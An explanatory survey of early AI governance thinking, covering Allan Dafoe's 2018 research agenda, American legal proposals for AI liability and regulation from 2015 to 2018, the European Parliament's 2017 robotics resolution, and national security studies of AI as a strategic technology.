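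Surveillance could also take a less oppressive form. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can analyze encrypted data without decrypting it, so police could search for signs of a crime without seeing everyone's messages. This might reduce the conflict between security and privacy, but the government would still decide what to search for.

Dafoe suspected that a useful AI political advisor would require something close to AGI and so would arrive late. He told Wiblin and Harris that governments could already build many of the tools for surveillance and repression with the AI of 2018. If he was right about both, governments would have these tools before citizens had useful AI advisors. However, chatbots that could explain a ballot measure were widely used within about five years, so his guess about advisors now looks too pessimistic.

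### Inequality and public opinion

Dafoe thought AI would very likely increase inequality. Digital products cost little to copy, so the best one can take most of a market, and AI greatly increases the number of products that companies can digitize. He also expected machines to displace middle-class workers, who would tend to end up in worse-paid jobs.

He cited signs that automation was already affecting politics. Using surveys from 17 European countries, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda had found that people whose jobs were easier to automate favored redistribution more. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig had found that people in 15 European democracies who were more exposed to automation supported nationalist and radical-right parties more. The two results are compatible, but they suggest that a forecast of job losses is not enough to predict what voters will demand.

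Dafoe used Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, to show that public opinion does not simply follow elite opinion. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant, but within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe concluded that researchers should try to anticipate such reactions, for example by asking people about imagined scenarios or studying groups that had already lost work to machines. The case is good evidence that the public can overrule cautious officials. But public alarm also helped to start a race, so raising concern about AI would not necessarily make governments more careful.

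Dafoe and Baobao Zhang later surveyed public opinion themselves. According to Dafoe's 2019 slides, the people most concerned about AI were more often female, poor, less educated and without computer science experience. Employees can also put pressure on their company. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2018 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Jessica Cussins described how Google's staff objected to Project Maven, the company's work for the American military. Google then published ethical principles for AI and said it would not renew the contract.

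### AI companies and national rivalry

A business has increasing returns to scale if it becomes more efficient as it grows. Suppose an AI service costs $100 million to build and almost nothing to run. The company must recover $100 from each customer if it has one million customers, but only $1 if it has 100 million. A larger company also collects more data, which it can use to improve the service and attract more customers. Dafoe feared that a few firms could therefore capture most of the value of AI services worldwide. The cost advantage would be smaller if each request needed a lot of computing power.

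Talent and investment also gather in places such as Silicon Valley, and countries without leading AI companies worried that they would be shut out of the most profitable part of the industry. One response was AI nationalism, in which a government treats AI as a strategic industry and builds up its own "champions". China, for example, had excluded Google and Facebook. Smaller countries might struggle to keep the benefits of the research they fund. Canada could fund AI research and then lose its researchers to California, although Dafoe noted that DeepMind had recently opened two Canadian offices.

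Competition for AI companies could also lead to what Dafoe called a race to the bottom in tax and welfare. As a simple illustration, suppose two countries each host companies with $10 billion in profits and tax them at 30 percent:

1. Each country collects $3 billion.
2. One country cuts its rate to 20 percent and all the companies move there. It now collects $4 billion, and the other collects nothing.
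3. The other country also cuts its rate to 20 percent and wins its companies back. Each now collects $2 billion, and each could gain by cutting again.

Both countries end up with less money for retraining or supporting people whose jobs have disappeared, just as more people need help. They could avoid this by agreeing on a common tax, if they could enforce it. The race also depends on companies being able to move. If a company's profits depend on customers or facilities in a particular country, that country can tax it without driving it away. Dafoe left open how far this was true of AI.

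He considered these economic questions most relevant as long as AI brought no strategic military benefit. Once it did, he expected security to dominate.

### State control and international agreements

In 2018 most researchers published their basic AI research openly. Dafoe thought a government might restrict that research or take control of it if officials came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a strategic military or even economic asset. He called this securitization. Officials' beliefs could be enough to cause it, even if AI proved less decisive than they expected. He asked how likely securitization was, which legal powers a state could use and how companies and researchers would react, but didn't estimate the likelihood.

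Dafoe's 2019 slides add some detail. They describe a project on how the American government and AI companies influence each other, and they list lessons that he and Waqar Zaidi drew from attempts to control nuclear technology. One lesson is that secrecy and fear bring power at home. If that applies to AI, a government that takes over research to protect its citizens from foreign rivals may also become harder for those citizens to restrain.

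Countries could try to avoid or end a race through informal norms, agreements, treaties or permanent institutions. Dafoe offered six conjectures about when countries are likely to cooperate, and compared AI with other fields on each one.

| Cooperation is more likely when | How AI compared, in Dafoe's view |
|---|---|
| Both sides have a strong interest in an agreement | Possibly better, if they come to see racing as a threat to everyone's survival |
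| They otherwise trust each other | Possibly better, because China and the West got on relatively well for potential arms race rivals |
| They agree on what compliance means | Worse |
| Others can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Worse, though new techniques might help |
| A side that is cheated loses little | Worse, though new techniques might help |
| Neither side gains much by cheating | Worse |

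The judgment about trust was already open to doubt, since elsewhere in the agenda Dafoe mentioned President Trump's trade war and Western complaints that China was extracting technology from foreign companies.

To verify an agreement, countries would first need a common standard for what counts as safe or permitted. Inspectors would then have to tell quickly whether a project met that standard, preferably without learning its technical secrets. "Breakout time" is how long a country that breaks an agreement needs to gain a dangerous advantage. Annual inspections could come too late if breakout time is six months, but other countries would have time to respond if it is three years.

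Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that this is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, had looked for activities that no country would undertake unless it was considering a bomb, so that a controlling body could concentrate on the sites involved. AI has few such activities because it is so widely dual-use. Large stocks of computing hardware may be the closest equivalent, but their owner can use them for both permitted and forbidden projects.

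Dafoe described four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest:

1. A safety agency would set common standards. He thought this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
2. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance and authorize countries to punish violations.
3. A stronger body would have the means to enforce the rules itself.
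4. An agency like the Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would develop the dangerous technology itself and have a monopoly on it.

Great powers would have to give up a lot of control to create the fourth body, and somebody would have to prevent it from becoming a tyranny. The United States took the Baruch Plan, a version of the 1946 proposal, to the United Nations, where it failed. Dafoe largely blamed Stalin for the failure and told Wiblin and Harris that it was not a clean test of whether binding international control can work. He also warned in an interview with the *Journal of International Affairs* that such cases may be a poor guide to AI, which involves different countries, private companies and much broader interests.

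### Ideal governance

The third part of the agenda, AI ideal governance, is about what institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough. It takes up about four pages, compared with 14 for politics. Dafoe called it the least developed part of both the document and the field.

Dafoe gave two main reasons for studying an ideal before working out what is feasible. People who know what they want can better steer toward it, and a shared vision can help rivals cooperate if it assures each of them that the outcome will be acceptable. The work could also be useful immediately, because an AI company and a future international coalition face similar problems. Both must commit to some common good and find a way to assure the people they answer to that their leaders are honoring that commitment.

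The first of the cluster's three subjects is values and principles. Researchers would study what publics, governments, companies and cultural groups want from AI and how to settle conflicts among them. Dafoe thought the two most important principles, security and autonomy, were in tension. For example, strict inspection of AI projects might prevent a disaster but would restrict the freedom of countries and individuals. Because people are still learning what they value, he also wanted principles that could "learn with us".

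Dafoe also asked which institutions and mechanisms could put those values into practice. AI safety, like conditional stabilization, might require central control or extensive surveillance. Any body with that much power would need safeguards against capture by a dictator and oppression of minorities by the majority. Countries use elections, independent courts, protected rights and federalism for this purpose, and he advised the field to recruit political scientists instead of trying to "reinvent good governance". But most of these protections developed within states, and a large part of the difficulty is that a world institution would need courts that great powers obey.

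The last subject, positive visions, is about persuading people to cooperate. Dafoe argued that the gains from safe AI and the losses from unsafe AI are both so large that it is foolish to fight over relative shares. But in his section on politics, he defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead. A country that expects a rival to use its lead to dominate others has good reason to care about relative shares, however large the total. The vision would therefore persuade rivals only if some arrangement protected whoever fell behind.

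Dafoe also argued for building long-term principles into institutions early, while the stakes are relatively low. His example was a commitment to share future wealth. If a company thinks it has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion in 30 years, and it discounts future costs by 5 percent a year, the promise costs it only about $2.3 million in today's terms, so it might well agree. But if it does become that rich, it will owe the full $1 billion and have a strong reason to find a way out. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can enforce the agreement later. In a later essay, *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, GovAI described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create institutions that last.

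Anyone who relies on the stakes being low also needs warning before they rise. An appendix on forecasting lists the properties of a good warning sign. It should be relevant, unambiguous and neither almost certain nor almost impossible in the near term, and people who forecast it well should also be good at longer-range forecasts. It should also be accurate, meaning that it nearly always appears when the important event is near and almost never otherwise. This is hard to achieve when the event is rare, for the same reason that the police system in Avinash's story would flag mostly innocent people. If there are several signs, they should not all depend on the same thing.

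### Where law and policy fit

Dafoe shifted the boundary between politics and ideal governance while developing the agenda. The third part of his earlier workshop slides, titled "AI Governance", included verification and the Baruch Plan. By August 2018 he had moved both to politics. Either placement is defensible, because verification is part of any ideal system and also a practical problem between rivals.

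Law, corporate governance and implementation are harder to place. Law comes up throughout the agenda, in questions about patents, taxes, constitutions and state powers over companies, but Dafoe gave it no section of its own. He also gave no section to how a company's directors, investors and staff should share control. He mentioned "policy" once beside politics and ideal governance, as a subject for later study, but did not develop it. In his 2017 Boston talk, he had said that designing and enacting policy would take a great deal of work, so he had not overlooked its importance.

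Dafoe added his fourth heading, policy, in a talk on 5 January 2019. His example, the Windfall Clause, suggests why he needed it. In the version quoted in his slides, a company would promise to distribute profits above a very high level, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. The aim of sharing benefits belongs to ideal governance, and a company's reasons for signing belong to politics. But the project also involved working out whether the promise was legal, who would receive the money and how to introduce the scheme. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Dafoe had said that policy usually refers to deliberate measures by governments or companies, while governance also includes norms and other influences that nobody planned. The original three parts covered the influences and the goals, but included little on how to draft and carry out a deliberate measure.

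GovAI soon spent more of its time on law and corporate governance. Its *Annual Report 2020* lists work on the Windfall Clause, antitrust, companies' intellectual property and researchers' responsibilities. In *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe later defined the field to include "policy and research efforts" as well as norms and institutions.

Even with a fourth heading, it is unclear whether researchers can study an ideal apart from politics. They have good reason to try, since people who consider only what powerful governments will accept today may never describe anything better. But Dafoe required an ideal to be politically stable and to suit the interests of powerful groups, and nobody can check either without studying politics. For example, he expected surveillance to strengthen authoritarian governments but also thought it might be needed to enforce a safety agreement. Whether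 a global monitoring system is ideal therefore depends on who would run it and who could stop them. Dafoe acknowledged that most research would have to draw on more than one part of the agenda, so the division is more useful for organizing reading than for separating research projects.

### How research influences decisions

Dafoe's 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* describes how research has influence, and this account makes gaps in the agenda seem less serious. He wrote that researchers first build up "assets", which include trusted advisors and a shared understanding of the risks as well as technical solutions and insights. Those assets later help a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state make an important decision well.

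He contrasted the "product model", in which research is valuable mainly for its written answers, with a "field-building model", in which most of the value comes from developing a community of knowledgeable and credible people. He guessed that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the written product. He still advised most people to concentrate on producing good research, because that is how they gain knowledge and a reputation.

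Dafoe's main example was again international control. He predicted that any plan written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". H.G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that neither could have known, such as espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and General Leslie Groves nearly prevented it. Dafoe concluded that the world would need experts in many fields who could adapt to the situation and had the trust of those in power.

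If he is right, the agenda's main use is to bring people into the field and help them learn, so it matters less that it contains few policies or that its parts overlap. But the 80 percent figure is a personal estimate from the director of a center that trained such people. It would also be hard to test, since a community can look well prepared for years before anyone makes the decision it prepared for. An agenda's headings also influence who joins the field. A lawyer who finds no section on law in the 2018 agenda may decide that the field doesn't need lawyers. Dafoe conceded in a footnote that written answers become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent, giving the example of drafting the constitution of an important new institution.

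## Legal scholars' proposals for regulating AI, 2015 to 2018

Before Dafoe published the 2018 agenda, several American lawyers had made detailed proposals for regulating AI. They began with harms that courts might soon face, such as a crash or an unfair hiring decision, then worked out who should pay, who knew enough to write the rules, and whether a new agency was needed. They generally expected to adapt existing law.

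### How robots unsettle legal categories

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compared robots with the internet. In the 1990s, scholars of "cyberlaw" had studied the features that distinguished the internet from telephones and computers, and the trouble they caused for existing rules. Calo did the same for robots and identified three distinguishing features: embodiment, emergence and social valence.

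Embodiment means a robot can act physically on the world. Ordinary software can lose someone's work or money but rarely injures anyone, and American courts have often protected software makers from claims for purely financial losses. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014), describes robotics as combining "the promiscuity of data with the capacity to do physical harm". If a household robot running an outside programmer's app spilled boiling water on somebody, a court would have to decide whether to treat the programmer like the maker of spreadsheet software or the maker of a faulty stove.

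Calo uses "emergence" to mean useful behavior that nobody specifically programmed. Liability for carelessness usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and a programmer may be unable to foresee what a learning machine will do. "Social valence" means that people respond to robots somewhat as they respond to living things. A man whose neighbor destroys his companion robot may feel that he has lost a friend, but the law would normally award him the price of a replacement.

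*Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*, from the University of Miami School of Law, describes a later project in which Calo found that judges commonly assume a robot can do only what someone has told it to do. A judge who believes this will look for the person who gave the order, even when there was no order.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, agreed that emergent behavior makes it hard to distribute responsibility among people. But according to the abstract on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he thought lawyers should not look for a technology's "essential characteristics" apart from how people use it. The same machine may be a tool in a warehouse and a companion in a nursing home, and social valence matters much more in the nursing home. Calo's features therefore work better as a list of places where a rule may fail than as a definition of robots.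 Cofone (2018) revised the list by dividing emergence into agency and unpredictability, and applied it to copyright and to tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury.

### Calo's policy roadmap

Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, moved from robots to AI in general and wrote for policymakers as well as lawyers. He thanked Brundage, among others, for sharing his thoughts. The essay covers five policy areas:

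- Justice and equity. Systems may work worse for some groups, and courts or welfare offices may rely on them for decisions that change people's lives.
- Use of force. Governments must decide how much control people should keep over weapons that select targets, and who answers for mistakes.
- Safety and certification. Somebody has to decide how safe a driverless car must be, and whether a program that diagnoses disease needs something like a doctor's license.
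- Privacy and power. AI can infer private facts from data that seem harmless, and companies with the most data have an advantage in building it.
- Taxation and displacement of labor. Governments that depend on income tax may lose revenue if machines replace workers.

Some questions span these areas, such as which institutions need expertise in AI and how governments should use their research funding and purchasing power. For example, an agency that buys only software it can inspect gives sellers a reason to allow inspection. Calo also wanted to remove legal obstacles to outside scrutiny, such as anti-hacking laws that could deter researchers from testing a company's system. He hoped officials would come to understand AI more accurately, and considered fears of an AI apocalypse a distraction.

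Calo's essay was, as Boing Boing (2017) described it, a well-ordered list of questions without answers, so a legislator could not have turned it into a bill. But in Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?*, he argued that officials need a high-level understanding of the technology and a strong sense of values more than detailed measures of progress. Dafoe wanted such measures, largely because he was working on a different problem. A government that wants early warning of superhuman hacking has to measure AI progress, while a judge can decide whether a bail program treats defendants fairly without knowing how fast computing power is growing.

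### Why AI is hard to regulate before and after it does harm

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by Matthew Scherer, a practicing attorney, outlined a statute. Scherer had received comments from Daniel Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser and cited *Superintelligence*, but he thought even people who doubted that AI threatened human existence could see that it would be hard to control.

A regulator first has to define AI. Scherer rejected definitions based on pursuing goals, because in a loose sense even a stamping machine has a goal. Definitions based on rational action would include harmless chess programs and exclude erratic systems that might be dangerous. His working definition covered machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. A pocket calculator may qualify under this definition, and he admitted that it was circular, but he argued that law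 often has to use imprecise terms. He proposed that an agency write the definition, revise it periodically and submit it to the legislature for approval.

Calo also told a California commission that AI has no consensus definition (*Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*, 2018). Lawmakers have continued to define it. Durbin and Hawley's US Senate bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, refers to systems that make predictions or decisions for "human- or machine-defined objectives", which is close to the goal-based approach that Scherer doubted.

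Rules that apply before an AI system's release are difficult to put into practice. A nuclear plant is large and easy to find, but a programmer can work on AI from a dorm room. Contributors to an AI system may live in different countries and write components years apart without knowing how others will combine them. For example, users had modified scikit-learn, a free machine learning library, more than 18,000 times by April 2015, and nine people made 19 changes on a single day that month. Outsiders may also be unable to see how the finished system works, whereas mechanics know how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together.

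Assigning blame after an AI system causes harm is difficult for some of the same reasons, and also because the system can learn. C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer, found that the tissue around a tumor predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells did, contrary to what doctors expected. Developers want unexpected results like this, but some could hurt people. A court might then treat what the system learned after its sale as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that relieves the original designer of liability. If courts did this routinely, victims could be left with nobody to sue.

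Scherer still thought regulation was possible. Large companies and governments had the money and computers to lead AI development, so regulators would probably know where to look. Courts already had rules for dividing liability when several companies' parts contribute to an accident. He assigned a different task to each branch of government. Legislators have democratic legitimacy but little time to master the subject, and one party had advised its new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Specialists at an agency can study a technology before it causes harm. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular accident, but they see the cases that went wrong, not the many people a system helped, and each side can hire an expert who supports its position.

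### Scherer's certification and liability scheme

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. A developer would test its system in a closed environment, perhaps without a network connection or any means of handling physical objects, and then give the agency the complete source code and test results. The agency would run its own tests and could limit a certificate to certain uses. A developer could lose its protection if it let retailers modify the system.

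Companies could sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. The makers and operators of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot learns over several months that cutting through a bicycle lane saves time. It hits a cyclist, whose medical bills and lost wages come to $600,000. One company wrote the software, another built the robot and a third operates it.

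1. If the system is certified and nobody has altered it, the cyclist must prove that a company was negligent, for example by showing that the software company ignored bad test results. If she wins but all the companies are insolvent and can pay only $200,000, she can claim the remaining $400,000 from a fund that the agency runs. If she can't prove negligence, she gets nothing.
2. If the system is uncertified, she needs to prove only that it caused her injury and what the injury cost her. She can collect the full $600,000 from any one of the companies, because their liability is "joint and several". Suppose the operator pays, and a court later divides responsibility 50 percent to the software company, 30 percent to the manufacturer and 20 percent to the operator. The operator can then recover $480,000 from the other two and bears $120,000 itself.
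3. If the operator altered a certified system, for example by raising its top speed, a judge holds a hearing before trial to find where it departed from the certified version. The software company and manufacturer remain liable only for negligence, and the operator is strictly liable.

The robot in this example also changed its own behavior. Scherer knew that learning makes harm hard to foresee, but he did not explain whether a certificate would still cover a system that had learned new behavior. A robot could lose its certified status by working as designed if the certificate no longer applied. Otherwise, the agency's tests may be a poor guide to how the robot behaves a year later.

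The scheme gives companies a strong incentive to seek certification. If they expected ten such injuries a year, and victims could prove negligence in two of them, strict liability would cost the companies $6 million a year and negligence liability $1.2 million. Certification would therefore save them $4.8 million a year, but the other eight victims would lose that amount. The fund would not help them, because it pays only people who have won their case. The scheme is therefore good for the public only if the agency's testing prevents enough injuries.

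A powerful developer of uncertified AI could require its customers by contract to cover its liability, which would shift the cost back to the operator. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable and would void such contracts. Strict liability also does little to deter catastrophes, because a company with $50 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage. Scherer acknowledged that catastrophic risks might require action beforehand, but his proposed agency could not ban uncertified systems, because he thought that power would stifle innovation.

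He also acknowledged the problems of expertise and delay. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn far more in private companies than in government, and specialists in today's methods may not understand the next ones. By the time a rule is adopted, the product may already have hurt people or become obsolete. He proposed hiring a mix of specialists that reflects research trends, letting urgent changes to testing rules take effect immediately, and approving new versions of certified systems faster. These measures would not close the pay gap. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which could pay market salaries. But the government would still need enough expertise to judge whether those regulators were doing their job.

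Without a statute, courts must decide whether AI is a product, which can bring strict liability, or a service, for which a plaintiff must usually prove negligence. Scherer foresaw this question. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court has since allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide.

### An FDA for algorithms

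*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed the kind of agency that Scherer had avoided, one that could keep a product off the market as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Andrew Tutt, a Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, had presented the idea a year earlier under the same title (Tutt, 2016), opening with a Google self-driving car that hit a bus in California. Google's engineers were unsure afterwards how much to blame the car.

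He thought such uncertainty would become normal. If a hiring program favors men, the cause could be a programming error, prejudice in the data it learned from, or chance, and it may be nearly impossible to tell which. He compared this with drugs, whose makers often can't predict their side effects or explain why they work.

The agency would first sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them. Tutt offered a sample scale:

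| Type | Nickname | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | The algorithm follows fixed instructions and is fully predictable. |
| 1 | Grey box | It is not fully fixed, but people can easily predict and explain what it does. |
| 2 | Black box | People find it difficult or impossible to predict or explain. |
| 3 | Sentient | It can pass a Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it is human. |
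| 4 | Singularity | It can repeatedly improve itself. |

Most algorithms would be near the top of the table and go unregulated. The scale is less useful at the bottom, where it measures ability instead of opacity. A Type 3 program can pass a Turing test, but that does not show it can feel anything, despite the nickname. A black-box system that runs a power grid could also do far more damage than a Type 3 program that only holds conversations. Tutt intended the agency to consider danger as well as type, but the table leaves danger out.

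He then set out powers of increasing strength. The agency could publish standards for design, testing and the division of liability. It could require companies to disclose anything from a general description of a system's likely errors to technical details they would prefer to keep secret. For the most dangerous uses, it could forbid sale until the developer proved the product safe and effective. It could also approve a product for limited use, such as a self-driving system for highways only.

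Approval could require a great deal of testing. Under one of his sample standards, the developer of a self-driving car would have to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even if the test cars had no fatal accidents, the developer would need about 265 million miles of driving. This is because, at the maximum permitted rate, the chance of having no fatal accidents over *m* hundred million miles is e^(−1.13*m*), which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 2.65. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12 years to drive that far. Approval for limited use would let the developer collect some of this evidence from paying customers, but those customers would then be taking part in the test.

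Tutt considered leaving the regulation of algorithms to the states or to existing agencies, such as the one that oversees car safety. He thought state rules would create a patchwork, and that separate agencies might regulate the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone. A single agency is a more attractive target for capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. He accepted that risk because he expected incoherence and inaction otherwise, and he noted that state legislatures are vulnerable to capture too. He also favored protecting the agency from political pressure, though that does little to protect it from industry.

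The strongest opposition came from people who wanted to delay regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) argued that innovation should continue unless there is a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with problems later. Tutt replied that algorithms were improving so quickly that regulators might go from being too early to being too late with almost no time in between.

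Tutt's main evidence was the history of the FDA. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine that contained a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by authorizing the FDA to review drugs before sale. It tightened the rules on testing after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. Tutt wanted to create an AI agency before AI caused a similar disaster. The history is good evidence that the public will demand regulation after a disaster, but weaker evidence that an agency founded earlier would know which rules to write. It also leaves out the people who died waiting for effective drugs to be approved.

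Software also differs from drugs in that a developer may update a program every week, whereas a pill keeps the same formula after approval. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) proposed a more adaptive approach for medical algorithms. Developers would disclose information about how their products work so that hospitals, doctors and insurers could keep evaluating them in use.

Lawmakers have since moved partly in Tutt's direction. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, found that the United States and the European Union had turned to risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm in advance. She explained in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI's harms are often widespread and hard to trace, which makes lawsuits difficult. But she warned that risk regulation brings problems already known from other fields.

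### Accountability and explanation

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six colleagues addressed automated decisions that can harm people without any accident. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a decision-maker accountable. Most people can't read code, and even an expert may be unable to tell from it whether the decision-maker used that program in a particular case.

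Their alternative uses cryptography. For example, a government office that selects visa applicants by lottery would publish a "commitment" before seeing the applications. The commitment works like a sealed envelope containing the office's rule and its source of random numbers. After the draw, the office would publish a mathematical proof that each result followed from the envelope's contents, without having to reveal all of them. Applicants could then check that officials did not change the rule to favor a friend.

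Kroll and his colleagues recognized the objection that an office can apply an unfair rule with perfect consistency. They suggested that designers could also build in and prove some kinds of fairness, provided that someone first makes the political choice of what fairness requires. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, examined AI systems that two American agencies used to help decide disability claims and to select targets for securities enforcement. They found shortcomings in administrative law's review of such tools, both before and after use.

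In a 2017 paper, the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Commentators had reported that the regulation, which took effect in May 2018, would let people demand an explanation of any automated decision about them. The only passage that mentions an explanation of a decision is in the preamble, which is not binding. The binding articles require an organization to tell people that it uses automated decision-making and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

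In 2017, Sandra Wachter and her colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not give people a right to an explanation of individual automated decisions. On their reading, a bank whose program refuses someone a loan must explain in general how the program works, for example that it considers income and past debts, but need not say why it refused that applicant. Some of the protections also apply only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might avoid them by having an employee review each refusal. Wachter and her colleagues wanted legislators to write a right to explanation into the binding text. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the regulation already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that such information is meaningful only if it helps people understand and challenge decisions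 about them, and that this amounts to a right to explanation.

### The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Parliament could not propose legislation, so it asked the European Commission to do so. It wanted a register of advanced robots, a European agency with technical and legal expertise, and a liability law that did not limit compensation merely because a robot had caused the harm. The Commission was to choose between strict liability and an approach that focused on whoever was best able to reduce the risk.

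The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, with a fund to pay for harm that no policy covered. This would help the cyclist in the earlier example more reliably than Scherer's fund, which would pay her only after she proved negligence. Once the responsible parties were known, their liability would depend on how much instruction they had given the robot and how autonomous it was.

The resolution's most controversial passage asked the European Commission only to study a future legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they caused. The idea had a precedent, since companies are already legal persons. But a robot has only the money someone gives it. If a manufacturer could put $50,000 in a robot's account and owe nothing further, a person with $600,000 in losses would be much worse off than under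 ordinary liability. In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal, partly because they feared it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The resolution itself stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

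## National security studies of AI as a strategic technology, 2017 to 2018

While legal scholars studied liability for injuries caused by robots, defense analysts studied how AI would change the balance of power between countries. Most wrote for American officials and assumed that the United States should keep its military lead. A few thought that pursuing that lead would create its own dangers, including accidents.

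### Why defense institutions took up AI

In 2014 the Pentagon announced a search for a new technical edge, which officials called the Third Offset Strategy. An "offset" makes up for an opponent's strength in one area with superiority in another. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger army, and from the 1970s it turned to stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. The third offset was vaguer, but according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, it sought superiority through AI, networked autonomous weapons, and people and machines working together to make quicker decisions.

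Project Maven, which began in April 2017, put the strategy into practice. American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's software was meant to pick out the objects that mattered. The Pentagon turned to Google for help because much of the best AI talent worked for commercial companies. It lost that help when Google's staff objected.

On 20 July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months later, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) listed both events alongside the US National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which named AI as a key technology. China's plan intensified an American interest in AI that was already evident in the Third Offset and Maven. In the Netherlands, the defense ministry helped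 to fund De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), a study of what AI meant for small and medium-sized armed forces.

### Allen and Chan's four comparisons

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote their Belfer Center report for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The press was covering it by 19 July 2017, the day before China published its plan. Allen and Chan argued that AI could become as transformative for national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology. They expected it to affect superiority in three areas:

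- **Military.** Weak states and armed groups could gain abilities that only major powers had. For example, a long-range delivery drone could carry a bomb to a precise target. Hacking operations that needed many skilled people could become largely automatic, with the tools for sale on the black market.
- **Information.** Intelligence agencies could collect and analyze far more data, but forged audio and video would make it easier to lie convincingly.
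- **Economic.** AI might bring a new industrial revolution and sharply reduce the demand for labor. Allen and Chan quoted the economist Larry Summers, who thought a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by 2050.

The espionage campaign Anthropic detected in 2025 came close to the automated hacking they described, but a well-funded group ran it rather than a buyer on the black market.

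Allen and Chan studied the government's record with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology to work out what it should do about AI. They considered how destructive each technology was, what it cost, how hard it was to build, how much its civilian and military uses overlapped, and how easily outsiders could monitor it.

Allen and Chan drew several of their lessons from particular episodes. In 1899 the great powers agreed at The Hague to ban the military use of aircraft. The ban expired after five years, and aircraft played a large part in the First World War. Allen told Simonite (2017), in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*, that some technologies are "so powerful as to be irresistible", and that militaries had reached the same view of AI. Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and the Soviets copied them for a fighter that Western pilots faced in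 Korea. Allen and Chan concluded that governments must sometimes restrain trade in dual-use technology as well as promote it. They also noted that the United States gave up biological weapons when it realized that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker enemies. In all four fields, safety improved once the government created organizations with the money and authority to work on it.

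They made eleven recommendations, organized under three goals.

| Goal | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Preserve American technological leadership | Run war games about AI, pay for long-term strategic analysis, and invest in ways to defeat an enemy's AI |
| Support peaceful and commercial use | Increase funding for basic research, and strengthen ties between security agencies and AI companies |
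| Reduce the risk of catastrophe | Study which uses of AI treaties should restrict, create AI safety organizations in the military and intelligence agencies, and fund research on fail-safe systems and on detecting forgeries |

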